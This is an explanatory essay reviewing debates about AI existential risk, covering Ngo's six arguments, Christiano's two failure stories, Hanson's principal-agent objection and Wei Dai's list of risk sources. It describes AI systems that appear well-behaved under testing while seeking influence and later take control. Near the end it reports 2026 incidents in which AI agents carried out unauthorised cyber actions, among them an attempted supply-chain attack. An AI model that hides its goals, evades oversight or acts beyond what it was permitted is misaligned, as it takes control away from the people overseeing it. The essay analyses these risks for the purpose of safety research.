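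Shah, an alignment researcher, thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when they are out of their depth. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and Dai saw Nazism and cults as cases where people had exploited such weaknesses in others without any help from AI. Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection, arguing that if a grand theory of society calls for killing a whole class of people, the gut feeling against killing keeps everyone safe. This is a good reason to be cautious about moral theories, but it offers little help with the creatures in the computer game, because people have little basis for instincts about them.

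Ngo considered giving the power to a group instead of one person. A small committee would be less erratic than an individual, but a larger one would have the well-known problems of democracy, and he doubted that any existing institution was much safer than an individual over thousands of years. He also thought AI might help keep values from drifting, and that people might be able to postpone the problem until civilisation was stable.

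### Misuse and large impacts

Ngo's fifth argument also assumes that AI does what its users intend, but the danger comes much sooner and from more ordinary failings. AI that is better than people at science could invent very destructive weapons faster than people learn to cooperate, and somebody malicious or irrational might use them. A government could use AI for surveillance, policing and psychological manipulation, making a totalitarian regime almost impossible to overthrow. People could also rely on AI for enormous projects, such as altering the climate, without checking it well enough, and a software bug could then cause a catastrophe. Hackers might attack those same projects or other critical infrastructure. Ngo referred to Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some inventions might devastate civilisation by default, for the wider danger from new technology.

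The sixth and most general argument was that AGI will probably have a very large impact on the world, so it is worth finding out how to direct that impact, even if we have no idea what form it will take. Ngo gave a weak and a strong version.

The weak version comes from Garfinkel's talk and compares AGI to the industrial revolution. Ngo repeated Garfinkel's warning that the long-term effects of such a change might be hard to influence, but he was more hopeful. He guessed that the change would happen faster than the industrial revolution did, which would put power in fewer hands during the transition and make the long-term effects easier to influence.

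The strong version compares AGI to a new species, much like Bostrom's comparison with gorillas. On this view, entities far more intelligent than humans will probably end up controlling humanity's future unless there is a reliable way to prevent it, and Ngo wrote that nobody had found one. This version doesn't specify how fast AI will improve or whether it will maximise anything, so it is harder to refute than the first argument, but it also gives much less detail about how humans would lose control.

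### Do the six pass the test?

A person can accept either the first or the third argument without accepting the other. Someone who expects gradual progress can reject the first and accept the third, and someone who expects one project to get far ahead of the others after a breakthrough can do the opposite.

The second argument, the target loading problem, and the third, the prosaic alignment problem, are harder to separate. A commenter named JanB could not see the difference, reasoning that the prosaic alignment problem exists only because nobody knows how to make an agent that tries to do what people want, which is the target loading problem. JanB asked whether the third argument was just a concrete story about how the second could lead to catastrophe.

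Ngo answered that the problem in the third argument could result from the problem in the second, which by then he mostly called inner misalignment, but could also result from outer misalignment, where the training objective is itself wrong. Christiano's profit-making organisation fits this answer, since it might pursue profit exactly as its designers intended, even though profit is a poor substitute for what people care about. The third argument therefore doesn't require the second, but without the second it depends on a premise much like one in the first, that nobody can specify human values well enough to train a system on them.

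The second argument gives a reason to expect AIs with the wrong goals, but it leaves out how they would do lasting harm. A believer has to add either a sudden takeover, as in the first argument, or a gradual loss of control, as in the third. Ngo agreed with JanB that the second and third arguments were different types of things.

Dai raised a similar doubt about the fourth and fifth arguments, which both seemed to be about humans being unsafe. If an AI with a good goal carelessly destroyed the world, people would call that a failure of AI safety, so Dai thought the same carelessness in humans should count as a failure of human safety. Another commenter, ESRogs, replied that the fifth argument is about people who are careless or malevolent in the everyday sense, while the fourth raises the possibility that anyone would be, given enough power and a strange enough situation.

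Ngo endorsed this answer and gave an example in which a few wise and benevolent people control the whole world, with an AGI that obeys their practical commands but cannot help them with ethics. The fifth argument would no longer apply, but the fourth would, because nobody knows of a form of government likely to work well over the very long term. Dai accepted the division, though not the names, and still thought that both belonged under "human safety". The fourth and fifth arguments pass Ngo's test better than the second and third do, because someone can consistently accept either one and reject the other.

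The sixth argument is not fully separate from the others, because anyone who believes that a maximiser will seize the world, or that AIs will come to own most of its resources, already believes that AI will have a very large impact. Summarising the post in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Shah (2019) went further and described the sixth as the overarching argument, that AI will have large effects and nobody has a strong account of why they must be good. He added that because the future is hard to predict, people who try to make this broad worry specific naturally arrive at different scenarios. Of the other five arguments, he was probably most worried about the first, restated without utility maximisation, and the second.

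Another way to test for independence is to remove one assumption and see which arguments this weakens. David Rooke complained that all six treated AGI as an independent agent, and preferred Drexler's picture of many specialised services. Ngo was sceptical of this picture but thought that, if correct, it would greatly weaken the first two arguments, somewhat weaken the third and leave the rest mostly intact. Shah also thought the last three would survive, and that the second and third might. Rooke was not persuaded that the sixth would, because he did not consider a collection of services to be a species.

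Ngo's answer to Rooke suggests that the first three arguments are somewhat correlated. Someone could believe one and reject the others, but all three are less likely to hold if AI never has goals of its own. The fourth and fifth do not depend on AI having its own goals.

A commenter called cole_haus suggested that the pattern might arise because a good outcome requires several things to go right, and each person focuses on the one that seems hardest. Engineers have to choose the right goal and get the system to adopt it, and the people in charge then have to use the system wisely. If this is correct, the risks add up even when each is modest. With four independent conditions and a 90% chance of meeting each, the chance of meeting all four is about 66%.

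### The argument from philosophical difficulty

Dai also complained that the list left out an argument that Dai had been making since the early days of the field, "apparently not very successfully". Dai soon reposted the complaint separately as *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). A good long-term future, Dai argued, depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and people do not know how to answer them. At first Dai could think of only three ways to succeed:

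- People solve all the important problems in advance and program the answers into the AI.
- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program the AI to do it.
- The AI learns to do philosophy from humans, or uses simulations of them.

Others had since proposed two more. In one, humanity could halt technological progress after developing AI but before colonising space, and spend thousands or millions of years thinking. In the other, AIs could remain under their users' control and protect the users who cared about philosophy, along with those users' share of the universe, until somebody found the answers. Dai thought the human safety problem and competition between AI developers would make all five hard to achieve without something going wrong.

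One reader dismissed this as an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list was never meant to be complete, but that finding only difficult solutions after years of looking is some evidence that the problem is difficult. Another reader asked whether people needed to solve philosophy to have a pretty good future, or only to have the best possible one. Dai admitted there was a significant chance that a pretty good future would be easy to achieve, but did not want to rely on luck.

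Shah was most optimistic about the last route, in which humans stay in charge and an obedient AI helps them work out the answers. Dai doubted that AI would help with philosophy as much as with technology, partly because there is more money in technical ability. If so, AI would widen the gap between people's powers and their knowledge of how to use them. Shah was unsure that this would happen. He suggested that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI may have more room to improve on them there.

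The missing argument is close to the fourth on Ngo's list, which Shah's newsletter described as a problem of unsolved philosophy. But it can apply where the fourth does not, because a ruler's values might stay stable for a billion years but have rested from the start on a mistaken belief about whether simulated creatures can suffer. By Ngo's test, Dai had a reasonable case for a seventh entry.

### The nuclear comparison

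Ngo was unsure what to make of so many arguments for the same conclusion. More arguments usually make a claim more likely to be true, but weak arguments are easy to invent, and a single strong one is better support than many weak ones. He also took the number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality, for much the same reason that Garfinkel worried about justification drift. Dai disputed whether this was fair to the field's founders.

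On the other hand, Ngo thought a complicated subject might naturally produce many lines of thought. He used a comparison he credited to Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared one for at least four reasons: deliberate use, accidental detonation, a chain reaction that spread much further than expected, and political destabilisation. Members of an anti-nuclear movement in the 1930s might therefore have disagreed as much as AI safety researchers did in 2019, but their overall concern would still have been justified.

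The comparison shows that a real danger can attract a jumble of arguments. But people could have made an equally varied list for a technology that turned out to be harmless, so the jumble doesn't itself indicate danger. The four nuclear fears also weren't equally good, since the runaway chain reaction never happened. Ngo suspected that other arguments that now seem silly would have seemed credible to people at the time.

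Ngo mainly concluded that the AI safety community was still confused about the problem it was trying to solve. He wanted researchers to publish more about the basic ideas, describe in detail how people might deploy AGI and how that could go wrong, and state which problem their work addressed.

### Ngo's revision

Ngo later wrote in a note at the top of the post that his views had changed significantly. He now considered the first three arguments and the strong version of the sixth facets of a single argument, which he called the "second species" argument, and he no longer really thought of the fourth as an AI safety problem. In his reply to JanB, he conceded that the post had not disentangled the arguments well enough. He developed the merged argument in a report, which he discussed with Daniel Filan in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). The copy of the post on Ngo's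 own blog lacks the note and still presents six distinct arguments.

The four merged arguments fit together fairly naturally. The comparison with a new species explains why humans might lose control, and target loading explains why the AIs that gain control might want something different from what humans want. The first and third arguments describe two ways this could happen, suddenly through one system or gradually through the economy, so someone who rejects the intelligence explosion can still accept the merged argument. But the objection that AI may never have goals of its own applies to most of the merged argument, and Ngo could no longer answer it by pointing to several independent arguments.

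Removing the fourth argument was more a decision about what the field should cover than a refutation. Ngo had already suggested that the human safety problem might be able to wait, and nothing in the note implies that people can be trusted with absolute power.

The note does not mention the other two arguments, misuse and the weak version of the argument from large impacts. The weak version gives a reason to study AI but does not describe a specific way things could go wrong. Two routes to disaster therefore remain on Ngo's revised list, in which people either lose control of AI or keep control and do terrible damage with it.

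## Tom Adamczewski's account of the dropped premises, 2019

Tom Adamczewski asked what remained of the argument in *Superintelligence* once newer writers dropped some of its premises. Ngo had started instead from the different worries he heard about AI.

Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* in February 2019, at the Governance of AI Programme within Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was about to start a new job, so he posted it on his blog on 25 May without revising it, although he thought it had significant flaws. He thanked Ngo, Shah and Drexler for their help. He also wrote that many of the ideas were originally Garfinkel's, so the essay develops Garfinkel's doubts more fully but does not independently confirm them.

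### What the discontinuity supports

Adamczewski found three features in Bostrom's argument: the alignment problem is the source of the danger, AI ability makes a discontinuous jump, and an existential catastrophe is likely. He argued that Bostrom's conclusion depends in three places on the jump.

The decisive strategic advantage is one idea that depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. If ability grows in small steps, the runner-up has a system almost as good as the leader's and can resist the leader.

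The jump also prevents trial and error. When progress is gradual, AI stays at each level long enough for people to use it, notice small accidents and fix their causes before systems become much stronger. Adamczewski thought a moderate jump might lead to accidents that kill thousands of people, but that only a very large jump could produce a single moment at which AI causes an existential catastrophe.

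Finally, the treacherous turn works only if a system is good at hiding its goals by the time it first has a reason to. Shah (2019) wrote in his newsletter piece *How arguments for AI risk have changed over time* that without a discontinuity, people would presumably catch weaker systems trying to deceive them, an argument Garfinkel later made too. *Continuity Assumptions*, a later post, adds that a model would not go from being very bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. In between, researchers would have a model that was inclined to deceive but not very good at it, which they could use to test alignment ideas and convince doubters.

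The second and third cases depend on whether people have enough time at each level of AI ability to learn from it. A continuous rise from harmless to overwhelming in a few weeks would leave people almost as little chance to correct mistakes as a sudden jump. The classic argument therefore requires either a jump or a very fast rise.

### Christiano's two stories

Misaligned AI could still be dangerous without the jump. Shah pointed out that a decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the best AI and the next best, while the gradual argument depends on the gap between AIs and humans. If AIs collectively have most of the intelligence and power, their values will shape the future even if no single system dominates.

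Adamczewski credited Christiano and Grace with the argument that human values will eventually lose their influence over the future unless people solve the alignment problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy. He noted that these newer arguments were generally much less detailed than Bostrom's, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided whether to call the result existential.

A month after Adamczewski finished writing, Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, told two stories about how this could happen.

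Christiano's first scenario begins with the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and see which ones work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such test, because it may take years to find out whether the advice was good. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between what society can measure and what people want.

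Companies would pursue profit, increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. When investors tried to spend their profits on improving the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

In the scenario Christiano called "going out with a whimper", people would notice such problems for a while and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for human reasoning, and people would have to leave fixing it to AI trained by the same trial and error. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really would be getting richer for a time, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

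The second story involves inner misalignment. Training tries out many ways for a system to think and act, and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to get influence. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. Many different goals give a system reason to seek influence, while few match the intended goal. On the other hand, training changes systems gradually, so they might acquire roughly the right goal before they are sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

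Testing might not remove influence-seeking, because if people give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, an influence-seeking system does best by seeming well-behaved. Such systems would make themselves useful until society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack might cause a few automated systems to go wrong, worsening the crisis and causing others to follow. At that point influence-seeking systems would gain more from controlling what came afterwards than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he thought a quieter version was possible, in which military leaders give an order one day and find it ignored.

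A later reviewer of Christiano's post described the second story as the classic treacherous turn, but spread across many systems in society. This turn does not require a jump in the systems' abilities, because the reward for misbehaving changes suddenly once people can no longer recover.

The first story faces a different problem. Corporations also have great power and goals that differ from the public's, so anyone defending the story has to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a later catalogue, raises this objection to a similar argument. Garfinkel made the related point that since the industrial revolution people have relied on more and more proxies, and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. Christiano would presumably answer that people still do the thinking inside companies and governments, and can change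 course when a measure stops working. His story is about what happens once that is no longer true, so the historical record is only a limited guide.

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk, Christiano guessed that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure includes the chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, he thought the loss would be close to 100%.

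### The objection from economics

Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about sudden takeoffs, was also unconvinced by Christiano's gradual version. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson (2019) compared it to the principal-agent problem in economics. A principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do something but cannot see everything the agent knows and does. The agent can use this to earn "agency rents", gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, and the principal may get less than they wanted.

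Hanson thought it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the work. If AI lets people do twice as much, they may lose twice as much to imperfect agents and still be better off. He added that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, in effect infinitely intelligent, and still find only modest rents. He also doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse by choosing cleverer advisers.

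Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if…*, replied with historical examples of deposed child monarchs. Richard III, protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. The main administrator of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, deposed its ten-year-old king after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study cases in which strong institutions punish agents who go too far, so Hanson's conclusion depends on whether institutions could do the same to powerful AIs.

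A commenter objected that Armstrong had selected the failures, and thought it more useful to ask whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. If they don't, the gap in ability between ruler and adviser may matter less than Armstrong's examples suggest.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson then reviewed the economic research in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), and asked Christiano whether his stories required extremely high agency rents. He said they did not, because AIs would earn ordinary rents at first and do the main damage later, when they used their accumulated wealth and influence for their own ends. If an agent spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal, the principal is worse off, but economists would not count the shooting as an agency rent.

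Carlier and Davidson concluded that the research neither contradicted Christiano nor helped much in judging whether he was right. They searched extensively and talked to specialists, but found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent. Economists have hardly studied whether cleverer agents cause more trouble, so their failure to find that they do is only weak evidence against it. Carlier and Davidson did think new models could help estimate how much wealth AIs might gain. More complex tasks and harder monitoring would probably raise rents, while competition would lower them, since copying an AI is much easier than training another worker.

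Hanson replied that they had misrepresented him. He said he had argued only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from ordinary agents has the burden of showing why, not that the research was strong evidence against high rents. He also complained that people can criticise any theory in any field for resting on unproven assumptions.

The dispute was partly about what Christiano meant. Carlier and Davidson admitted that his first story could be read as predicting that people would become poorer in absolute terms, which is the claim Hanson attacked. On Christiano's account, people might be richer than ever but have a shrinking share of influence over the future. Economic models of employers and workers do not address whether that is a catastrophe.

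Researchers have since applied the same framework to real AI systems. In a comment under Hanson's post, a co-author of a 2023 paper by Phelps and Ranson reported that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the aims of the people they were working for in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals. Both papers support treating AIs as imperfect agents, but neither establishes how large the eventual losses would be.

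### Misuse, war and value erosion

Adamczewski also discussed three risks that do not depend on misalignment or on a jump in AI capabilities. People might misuse AI, AI might make war between great powers more likely, and people might gradually lose what they care about because competition rewards something else (value erosion). A possible historical example of value erosion is farming, which, in Garfinkel's account, spread because communities that refused it fell behind.

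Adamczewski thought these risks were rarely existential in scale. In summarising the essay, Shah added that nobody had worked them out in detail and that it was unclear why they were specific to AI, since any important technology might be misused or upset the balance of power. Shah himself thought "those could be risks", but he had no idea how likely they were.

A danger is no smaller because other technologies share it, but this does matter to someone deciding whether to work on AI or, say, diplomacy. If many technologies pose the same danger, work on the general causes of war might achieve more than work on AI alone.

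The same issue of Shah's newsletter described a mechanism that does seem specific to AI. Wei Dai had argued that companies stop growing partly because coordinating their staff becomes harder as they grow. If AGIs all served one person's goals, much of that difficulty would disappear and organisations could become far larger. Shah found this quite compelling, assuming people could build such AGIs, and thought it should mainly increase concern about stable authoritarian regimes. For example, a government's AI propaganda might be so effective that it won every election regardless of how it governed. Earlier technologies still left rulers dependent on soldiers and officials who had their own interests.

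Such a regime could also last, which matters when judging the scale of the harm. A great-power war might kill hundreds of millions of people, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. Value erosion might be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, but only if it was permanent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is more pessimistic than Adamczewski was, and lists misuse, great-power war and authoritarian lock-in alongside loss of control as sources of catastrophic risk.

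### Would people fix misalignment early?

Adamczewski's hardest question was for Christiano and Grace. If AI improves gradually, why wouldn't people fix misaligned systems while they are still weak?

Shah was not satisfied with the idea that they would. He thought people might see the problem early and still find it hard to fix. He also thought a misaligned system could be "aligned enough" for its level of ability to be useful, which would give its owner a reason to keep using it. Shah expected people to manage in the end, but mostly because he had a general faith in humanity's ability to deal with problems, rather than a specific account of how they would fix this one.

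Christiano gives another reason for doubt in his post. People may not pay for an expensive solution until a serious failure frightens them, and if they are good at stopping small failures, they may never have a medium-sized one to warn them.

A commenter on Adamczewski's essay accepted that slower progress would help, but asked how slow it had to be. The commenter was fairly confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less and less sure about faster ones. In the commenter's example, AGI accidents get worse for years or even decades. Alignment is so difficult that nobody gets it right, or safe systems are so much weaker that people keep experimenting with dangerous ones. Each accident starts a bitter political fight. Some countries ban the research, while others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help with alignment. The accidents keep growing until one is an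 existential catastrophe.

This example shows that people can have decades of warning about a problem and still not solve it. Others were more confident that a warning would come. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan told Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, that he expected a clear sign before it was too late. If none came, he thought the most likely reason would be that people had not made enough of the right measurements.

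Several incidents in 2026 bear on both questions. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine test of hacking ability. They discovered that AI agents had been acting against real people and organisations without permission. Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 such actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The worst was an attempt to plant harmful code in a piece of open-source software. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

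People did notice this misbehaviour before it led to disaster, as Adamczewski's question assumes they would. But AISI told Cyber Daily that it had not expected the behaviour to be so severe. It had thought that models with alignment training might not need explicit instructions to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). The conditions were also unusual, because the agents had open internet access with some safety filters switched off, and AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which it thought pushed the agents towards more transgressive methods.

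Noticing the behaviour was only a first step towards explaining it. On 23 October, nearly three months later, AISI published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on.

OpenAI took longer to notice some of its own cases. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI disclosed six incidents in September and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. A month later it disclosed four more. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI classed two of these four as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

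These incidents support the prediction that AI would misbehave visibly before it could cause an existential catastrophe, although cases that no one noticed can't be counted. They are less reassuring about whether developers would fix faults in time, because a delay of months may be long enough to build stronger systems with the same fault.

### Reasons for prioritising AI

Adamczewski wanted people working on AI to make clear which arguments had persuaded them. Their answers would affect which research was most useful and how much money the field should receive, and would help them avoid misunderstandings with sceptics. For people concerned mainly with the long-term future, he described three possible attitudes, which he presented as simplified types:

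- They think a discontinuity is probable, and would reconsider their choice of AI if they stopped thinking so.
- They have reasons for choosing AI that do not depend on a discontinuity.
- They choose AI because a discontinuity is possible, and its exact probability matters little to them because they see no other plausible way to influence the long-term future.

A commenter thought this left out a common view, that a discontinuity is unlikely but still likely enough to deserve serious attention given the stakes. The commenter had the impression that a large share of the people motivated by a discontinuity held this view, but didn't know the community well enough to say how large. The commenter added that outsiders often assume anyone who works on existential risks expects them to happen, when most of the people who do this work think they probably won't.

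The difference would matter if new evidence cut the estimated chance of a discontinuity from 20% to 1%. Someone who saw no other way to influence the long-term future would keep working on AI, but someone who had thought 20% was high enough to justify the work might switch to preventing pandemics.

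## Wei Dai's open list of risk sources, from March 2019

In early 2019 Wei Dai found it hard to keep every cause of AI risk in mind. Dai spent a couple of hours writing down the main ones, posted them on 21 March as *The main sources of AI risk?* (2019), and asked readers what was missing. The list began with 26 items and reached 35 in August 2021. By then Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had become its co-author and maintainer.

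Most items are a single line naming something that could go wrong, with no argument that it will. But Dai linked some of them to longer posts.

### The items

Dai did not sort the items. They fall roughly into seven groups, although several could go in more than one.

| Group | March 2019 | Added by August 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 7 | 2 |
| Philosophical error | 5 | 0 |
| Corrupted values | 4 | 1 |
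| Competition | 7 | 0 |
| Conflict between AIs | 2 | 2 |
| Concentrated power | 0 | 2 |
| Dangerous technology | 1 | 2 |

**Technical failure.** One item is an ordinary coding error, such as a stray minus sign that makes an AI pursue the opposite of what people want. Kokotajlo suggested a real example from OpenAI, where a bug reversed the sign of the reward used to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model. While the researchers slept, the model learned to write the kind of text that people had rated lowest.

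Another item, suggested by Michael Cohen, is that nobody knows how to give an AI any goal about the real world. This resembles Ngo's target loading problem. Suppose an indestructible magic box displayed the true amount of good in the world, and engineers built an AI to make that number as high as possible. The AI might take over the world and tamper with the camera it uses to read the display.

**Philosophical error.** A metaethical error is a mistake about what morality is, and a metaphilosophical error is one about how philosophical reasoning works. An AI built on either could reason carefully and still reach terrible conclusions. "Mind crime" is harm to minds inside a computer. For example, an AI might predict people's behavior by simulating them in such detail that the simulations can suffer.

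**Corrupted values.** Dai had already warned that AIs might manipulate people's values. His list adds the opposite danger, premature lock-in, where somebody permanently builds today's idea of what is good into an AI, mistakes included. An attempt to protect values from corruption could therefore lead to lock-in. Another item is AIs that do too little to stop their users from reasoning badly about philosophy, and so end up with the wrong values. Dai called the missing safeguard "metaphilosophical paternalism".

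Wei Dai's list suggests that AIs that maximise a definite utility function may cooperate with one another more easily and be harder to talk out of their goals, so they could outcompete AIs with vaguer, more human values. It also includes the risk that computing power might become too cheap, presumably because more people could then build dangerous systems.

**Conflict between AIs.** One AI might extort another by threatening to do something the other considers terrible, and then carry out the threat. In a commitment race, each side gains by being the first to bind itself to a tough position, so both may commit before thinking it through.

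William Saunders suggested a subtler problem, in which people know how to align one AI with one person but not many AIs with many people. Suppose two people with different beliefs share an AI. Each expects to be right, so both may accept a deal that gives more control to whoever makes better predictions. The loser could end up with little say over the future because of a mistake about something irrelevant. In the comments on *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, Dai pointed to a paper on "spurious unanimity", which questions whether such agreement should count for much when people have incompatible reasons for it.

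The economics of AGI might concentrate power among the people who oversee it. Saunders added that a religious or ideological group might use AI to impose its values on everyone else. He thought engineers could make this more or less likely, since they decide when a system acquires its values and how many people's values it includes.

**Dangerous technology.** AI might speed up the invention of dangerous technology more than it improves people's wisdom in using it. Research tools might also make weapons of mass destruction so cheap that many people could destroy the world, or give powerful states and organisations the means and a motive to devastate civilisation. None of this requires an AI with goals of its own. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, and that many people mistakenly dismiss existential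 risk because they find a rogue AI implausible.

### What the list was for

Dai wanted to be able to say that if none of the items happened, people would have mostly eliminated existential risk from AI, "at least as far as we can determine". The list could support that claim only if it covered every major route to disaster, because any route it left out could still happen. Overlap between items does little harm, since checking the same risk twice only wastes some time.

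Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. One commenter proposed an entry for "something we haven't thought of", which would make the list nominally complete but give nobody anything to check. Another thought the best defence against unknown dangers was to find simple measures that deal with several known ones at once. For instance, an AI that inspected code for harm before running it might catch both inner misalignment and mind crime. A third commenter replied that a thorough inspection might be as complex as running the code, and just as harmful.

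In January 2020, the Alignment Newsletter summarised interviews with four researchers who expected AI safety problems to be solved without extra help from people focused on the long-term future. Dai used the list to question their optimism. He asked whether they had overlooked the other sources on the list, judged them not worth addressing, used "AI risk" in a narrower sense, or not been asked about them. Shah replied that in his case, he partly did not find the other sources worth addressing, and partly they had not come up.

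Shah also thought most people understood "AI risk" to mean accidents caused by an AI pursuing the wrong goals, a definition that excludes much of Dai's list. Dai used the term for any existential risk that AI causes, including through philosophical mistakes, because the technical and philosophical problems blend into each other.

### Counting routes to disaster

Dai also wanted to emphasise that AI risk is disjunctive, meaning that disaster could come by many separate routes and blocking one leaves the others open. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* defines a disjunctive model as one in which any of several conditions is enough to cause a disaster, so the disaster is at least as likely as the most likely condition. In a conjunctive model, the disaster happens only if all the conditions hold, so it is at most as likely as the least likely one. Both models are simplifications, since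 a disaster might happen either when two conditions hold together or when a third holds on its own.

Dai admitted that the list was not fully disjunctive, because some items are causes or subcategories of others. Poor global coordination, for example, is on the list partly because it could leave too little time for safety research, and that lack of time is also an item. Christiano's influence-seeking systems may combine two other items, wrong goals and inner misalignment. Dai mostly gave a source its own number when drawing attention to it seemed important.

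Overlap between sources can greatly change the total risk. Suppose three sources each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 27.1%. If they are three names for the same source, the chance is only 10%.

Sources that share a premise fall in between. Suppose none of the three can happen unless AIs develop goals of their own, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance. Each source still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 20% × 87.5%, or 17.5%.

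The length of a list is therefore weak evidence about the size of the risk. It also depends on how finely the author divides the dangers. If each item independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the original 26 would give a 23% chance of at least one, and the later 35 would give 30%. Alexey Turchin, who had drawn his own map of possible AI failures, commented that people could imagine about 100 of them. On the same assumptions, his count would give 63%. An author who splits one danger into two entries should divide its probability between them, but this is easy to forget when every entry looks like a separate danger.

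Links between conditions have the opposite effect when disaster requires several safeguards to fail. If three safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, all three fail 12.5% of the time if they fail independently, but 50% of the time if they always fail together. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related point about a model in which several layers of protection stand between humanity and catastrophe. He argues that when people have no basis for preferring one estimate to another, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it might first seem.

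Richard Ngo challenged the disjunctive claim in an exchange with Dai in May 2020. He thought nobody had written even one blog post criticizing most of the arguments behind the list, and that the few well-studied arguments made the others seem more credible than they were. He asked whether Dai would still find the others compelling if he imagined that Yudkowsky was wrong about intelligence explosions and Christiano was wrong about influence-seeking AI. Dai replied that many of them were written for that situation, in which AI improves without an explosion and tries to do what its users intend. Ngo accepted this answer and withdrew the question.

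He still doubted that the arguments were good enough to rely on. After looking at three of Dai's posts, he thought they used ideas such as metaphilosophy at too abstract a level. He suggested that someone a thousand years ago might have been just as sure that the most important task was to make progress in "metatheology".

Dai answered that the damage civilisation can do to itself has grown with its power, and that superhuman AI will be more powerful than anything before it. Dai argued that before the nuclear age, someone with Ngo's standards might have worried only about a bomb igniting the atmosphere, because that was the one danger anyone had worked out in detail. Dai argues well that some risks on the list do not depend on the classic argument, but shows much less about how likely each one is, and an independent risk with a tiny probability adds very little to the total.

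An argument Christiano made in one of the interviews in Shah's newsletter also counts against long lists of large risks in general. He reasoned that few things can each reduce the expected value of the future by 10%, because otherwise almost no value would be left. Twenty-six separate 10% cuts would leave about 6%.

A commenter objected that Christiano's reasoning is about where the value lies, not what is likely to happen. For someone falling from a 90-storey building, most of the hope lies in the chance of a net below, but they will almost certainly die. Another commenter defended the reasoning as a guide to action, since people can achieve more in a world where the future is not already almost lost. Even as a guide to action, the reasoning cannot show that a long list of risks is wrong about the dangers.

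In a January 2024 comment on MIRI's new strategy update, Dai estimated the risks in a much simpler disjunctive model. Dai gave about a 50% chance of doom from a failure of alignment, and about a 50% chance of doom even if alignment succeeded. "Doom" included losing most of the future's potential value, even without extinction. If every failure of alignment leads to doom, these figures imply a total risk of about 75%, which solving alignment would reduce only to about 50%.

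In the same discussion, someone replying on MIRI's behalf said the list was very long and not designed for policymakers. They also worried that telling governments about people misusing AI would encourage governments to race to build it first. Dai, who found the items about equally important, suggested choosing a few that suited the audience and linking to the full list so that nobody thought those few were the only risks.

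### The additions and the missing encyclopedia

Dai added four items in June 2019, two from Saunders, one from Cohen and one that Dai had thought of since posting. The list gained five more, dated between February 2020 and August 2021, while Kokotajlo maintained it. One was "demons in imperfect search", a problem related to inner misalignment in which part of a system exploits flaws in the search process that produced it. Another was that persuasion tools might damage people's collective ability to work out what is true so badly that they stumble into some other disaster.

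Six of the nine additions are about how people share power, deal with one another or use AI as a tool. The first version had no item specifically about power becoming concentrated in a few hands. The list had no item on cheap weapons of mass destruction until August 2021, although Turchin's own classification of AI failures included using narrow AI to create advanced weapons, such as biological ones. Dai evidently began with problems in philosophy and AI design, and other people helped add the political risks.

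The additions also depended on who happened to comment and which suggestions the maintainers accepted. One reader suggested that an AI might learn human values correctly but fail to carry them over when its understanding of the world changed, for instance after discovering that atoms have parts. The maintainers never gave this risk its own number on the list.

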